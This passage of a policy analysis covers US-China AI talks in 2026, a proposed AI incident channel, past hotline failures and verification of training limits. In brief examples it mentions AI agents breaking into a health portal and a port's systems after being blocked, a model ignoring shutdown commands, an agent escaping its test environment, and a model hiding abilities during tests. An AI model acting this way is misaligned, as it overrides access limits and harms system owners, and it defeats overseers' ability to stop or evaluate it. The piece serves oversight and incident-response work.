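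The American and Chinese passages on AI, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, though the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" in the American one and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The White House also used the term "super intelligence", its name for all AI, and said the two leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Xi may have agreed to the term only to be polite. The name hardly matters, but the White House had announced an agreement that the Chinese government's document contradicted within a day.

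### Whether the November talks took place

On 10 November Bessent said that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September, however, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

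Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, and that Trump listed "super intelligence", farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

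The leaders therefore discussed AI in November, but neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's interview mentions the promised round of the AI dialogue, an exchange of testing methods or the opening of the incident channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", a phrase that appears in neither of those sources. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

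| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised misuse of AI, including by China | Objected to American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| New York, September 2026 | Proposed an alert system for AI incidents | The teams discussed "AI-related issues" |
| Washington, September 2026 | "SI" dialogue and incident channel | "AI" dialogue and incident channel |
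| Shenzhen, November 2026 | The leaders agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions | Xi called for AI to stay under human control |

The Shenzhen accounts may describe the same conversation. Xi might have made a general remark about human control that Bessent took as a commitment, or Beijing might have agreed and chosen not to publicise it. Bessent's description is also ambiguous, because he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". A warship's defences may have to choose and shoot down incoming missiles within seconds, without human control. That would break a rule covering all military decisions, but a rule covering only major actions might well allow it. If the two governments remember different versions, one could later accuse the other of breaking a promise it never thought it had made.

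### How an incident channel would work

It is unclear whether the channel exists yet. Kevin Rudd, the Asia Society's president, told Chinese television in the autumn that he understood it was already running, but in November Bessent spoke only of an agreement to establish it. Public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's security centre told Lim and Kok that the channel would need designated contact points, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures.

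Each country would need one contact office, staffed day and night by people allowed to send a first message without waiting for a minister. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, would be an obvious choice, but it is one of the agencies that accused six Chinese companies of copying models. The Huxiu commentator noted in September that no Chinese body had publicly taken responsibility for the line.

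The offices would also need to agree on what counts as an incident. American and Chinese experts define "loss of control" differently, so it would be safer to classify incidents by their effects. Neither government has published any classes or deadlines, but a simple scheme might look like this:

| Incident | Example | First message |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in the other country | An agent is inside a hospital's systems | Within 1 hour |
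| Activity that could look like an attack | Agents scan a power grid or naval network | Within 1 hour |
| A fault the other country may share | A widely used model ignores shutdown commands | Within 72 hours |
| A contained near miss | An agent leaves its test environment but harms nobody | In a quarterly summary |

The rules for reporting nuclear accidents offer a model for the messages. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, by which time workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. That September, governments adopted a convention on early notification, which both the United States and China later joined. It calls for the time, place and nature of an accident, its likely cause and how the radiation is expected to spread. A message about an AI agent could similarly give the time, the systems affected,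 the network addresses the agent is using, whether anyone has stopped it, and how to block it. It should also list what the sender doesn't yet know, so that a later correction doesn't make the first message look like a lie.

Deadlines for governments are less useful if the government itself learns of an incident late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal. OpenAI noticed in August and told Australia on 10 September, according to CCTV News. A one-hour deadline for governments would not have helped in June, because nobody in Washington knew about the break-in. The deadline would have to run from when the company finds out, and the law would have to require the company to tell its government. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was a key element missing from the proposal.

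### One break-in, with and without a warning

Suppose an American company sends an AI agent to collect shipping data. A login page at the Chinese port of Ningbo blocks it, so the agent finds a flaw, breaks in, copies some files and tries to change others. The port's engineers trace the intrusion to rented servers in Virginia and report it to Beijing.

Without a channel, Chinese officials have good reasons to suspect the American government. American intelligence agencies have hacked Chinese networks, and a major port would be a sensible target in a war over Taiwan. The company hasn't noticed anything. When Beijing protests, American officials ask their own agencies and truthfully deny responsibility, but a guilty government would also deny it. Beijing might then order its hackers to break into an American port's networks. The Americans there wouldn't know about the Ningbo incident, so they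 would see an unprovoked attack.

With a working channel, the company detects the break-in, stops the agent and calls the American contact office. The office sends Beijing the addresses and the time the agent stopped, possibly before the port has finished its own investigation. Chinese engineers can check the report for themselves by seeing whether traffic from those addresses ended at the reported time.

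An American warning is much more persuasive if it arrives before China complains. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 60 per cent chance that the break-in was deliberate. If it was an accident, the chance of an early and detailed American warning is 0.8. If it was a spying operation, the chance is only 0.2, because a warning would expose it. An early warning therefore lowers the probability that the break-in was deliberate to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.32), or about 27 per cent. But after a Chinese protest, a spy agency might well invent a runaway agent to excuse itself. If the chance of that is 0.7, the estimate falls only to 57 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why sending the warning an hour earlier could matter more than adding another page of detail.

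The channel would help less if criminals downloaded a Chinese open model and used it to attack an American hospital. No company would be monitoring the model's use, so Beijing might not know about the attack. Bessent has already complained that "dangerous" Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks, and American officials might interpret China's silence as concealment.

### Why earlier hotlines failed

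American and Chinese leaders have had a direct telephone link since 1998, and their defence ministries since 2008, but these lines have often failed when they were needed. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake and killed three people. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, and President Clinton did not speak to President Jiang Zemin for a week.

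In April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft landed on the island with 24 people aboard. Chinese officials did not answer the American ambassador's calls for hours and held the crew for 11 days. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. His ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

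The equipment was not the problem in any of these cases. Chinese officials often want to settle their position in private before they speak, and a junior officer who answers too soon takes a personal risk. Many Chinese officials also suspect that a reliable hotline would encourage the United States to operate closer to China's coast, because it could always call to explain.

The incident channel might work better because a warning about an AI agent is useful even if the recipient only reads it, whereas the callers in 1999, 2001 and 2023 wanted a conversation. CCTV News points out that the Moscow-Washington line also carried text, which leaves time to translate and consult. Chinese commanders do sometimes take calls. In October 2020 and January 2021, America's top general, Mark Milley, called his Chinese counterpart to assure him that the United States was not about to attack.

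The channel would be most likely to fail after an AI incident that killed people or embarrassed a leader, because officials would then need permission to speak. Regular practice would make the early messages after an incident more routine. The two offices could exchange a test message every week and rehearse an invented incident twice a year, so that they would notice a missed reply before a crisis.

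### Whether trust has to come first

Some observers think the channel and the dialogue will achieve little until the two governments trust each other more. George Chen, of the advisory firm The Asia Group, called the New York meeting a success but told Lim and Kok that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". The hotlines support his view, because they are of little use if one side won't answer. China also suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, which shows that a narrow arrangement can fail because of an unrelated dispute.

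Sun replied, in effect, that the channel doesn't need "strategic mutual trust", only an acceptance that both countries are vulnerable. A Cold War agreement supports this view. In 1972, while supporting opposite sides in Vietnam, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to prevent dangerous incidents between their navies. Neither navy had to believe the other was friendly, as long as both wanted to avoid losing ships by accident.

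Whether trust must come first probably depends on what a government loses if the other side cheats. In the Ningbo example, warning Beijing helps Washington even if China never sends a warning in return, because it makes retaliation less likely. Sharing a newly discovered weakness in a widely used model is riskier, since the other side could exploit it and keep quiet about its own discoveries. Limits on training powerful models are riskier still, because a government that secretly broke them might gain a lasting lead. Each side would need a way to check that the other was keeping to such limits, since neither goodwill nor a hotline would be enough.

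### What inspectors could check

Some facts about AI development are already easy to verify. Satellites can photograph large data centres and the power lines that supply them. Anyone can download a Chinese open model and test it. Chinese testers know less about the strongest American models, which they can't download. Outsiders can also compare published laws and safety reports with how companies behave, at least where the results are visible.

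It is much harder to verify what happens inside a data centre. The same building can be used to train a new model, run an old one for customers or simulate the weather. Outsiders also can't see models that a company uses only internally, or be sure that a model hasn't hidden an ability during a test. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions may be the hardest to verify, because a software update could remove human involvement from a weapon the day after it passed inspection.

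In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a way to verify limits on AI training. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Developers would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would check whether snapshots from a random sample of chips matched the records.

The sample could be small. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent, for a forbidden run. Each randomly chosen chip has a 99 per cent chance of not having been used in that run. If inspectors check 300 chips, the chance that none was used is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent, so they would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that was.

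This works only if the inspectors can trust the snapshots and have a complete list of chips, because they would never sample an undeclared chip. Assuming a price of roughly $30,000 each, the Hao Global smuggling case alone would have involved about 5,000 chips. Today's chips also don't keep records of this kind, and both governments would worry that inspectors might steal the models they were examining. Verifying a limit on training therefore still requires research, while the incident channel could start with technology that both countries already have.

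### Safety without a bargain

The two governments might also make AI safer without agreeing on any limits. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks of its own AI for its own security, whatever the other did. Talks would help each country improve its safety methods and see what the other was doing. Without that information, Sheehan argues, leaders will assume the other side is sacrificing safety to win the race.

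Sheehan considers trust between the two powers unrealistic and unnecessary. American officials can't take China's word that it is testing AI models for a dangerous ability, but over several meetings they can often tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about such testing. These meetings would correct beliefs about competence more than beliefs about intentions, as the early Brookings-Tsinghua memos did.

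Sheehan would have the two countries share some testing methods. For example, a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. The United States could also learn from how China registers and tests models, without adopting its censorship. But Sheehan would walk away if Chinese officials offered safety measures only in return for chips, because he thinks a government that saw safety as a concession would carry out the measures badly. Salib, by contrast, would use trade restrictions as a bargaining tool.

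Even with better information, countries relying on parallel safety won't adopt some measures that would benefit them both. Suppose a safety measure is worth $3 billion to the country that adopts it and another $3 billion to its rival, because an AI disaster could cross the border. If the measure costs $2 billion, each country will adopt it alone. If it costs $4 billion, neither will, although each would gain $2 billion if both did. Sheehan accepts that his approach might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops. Countries would probably run routine tests for biological weapons knowledge on their own, but they probably wouldn't hold back a finished model for six months while a rival releases its own.
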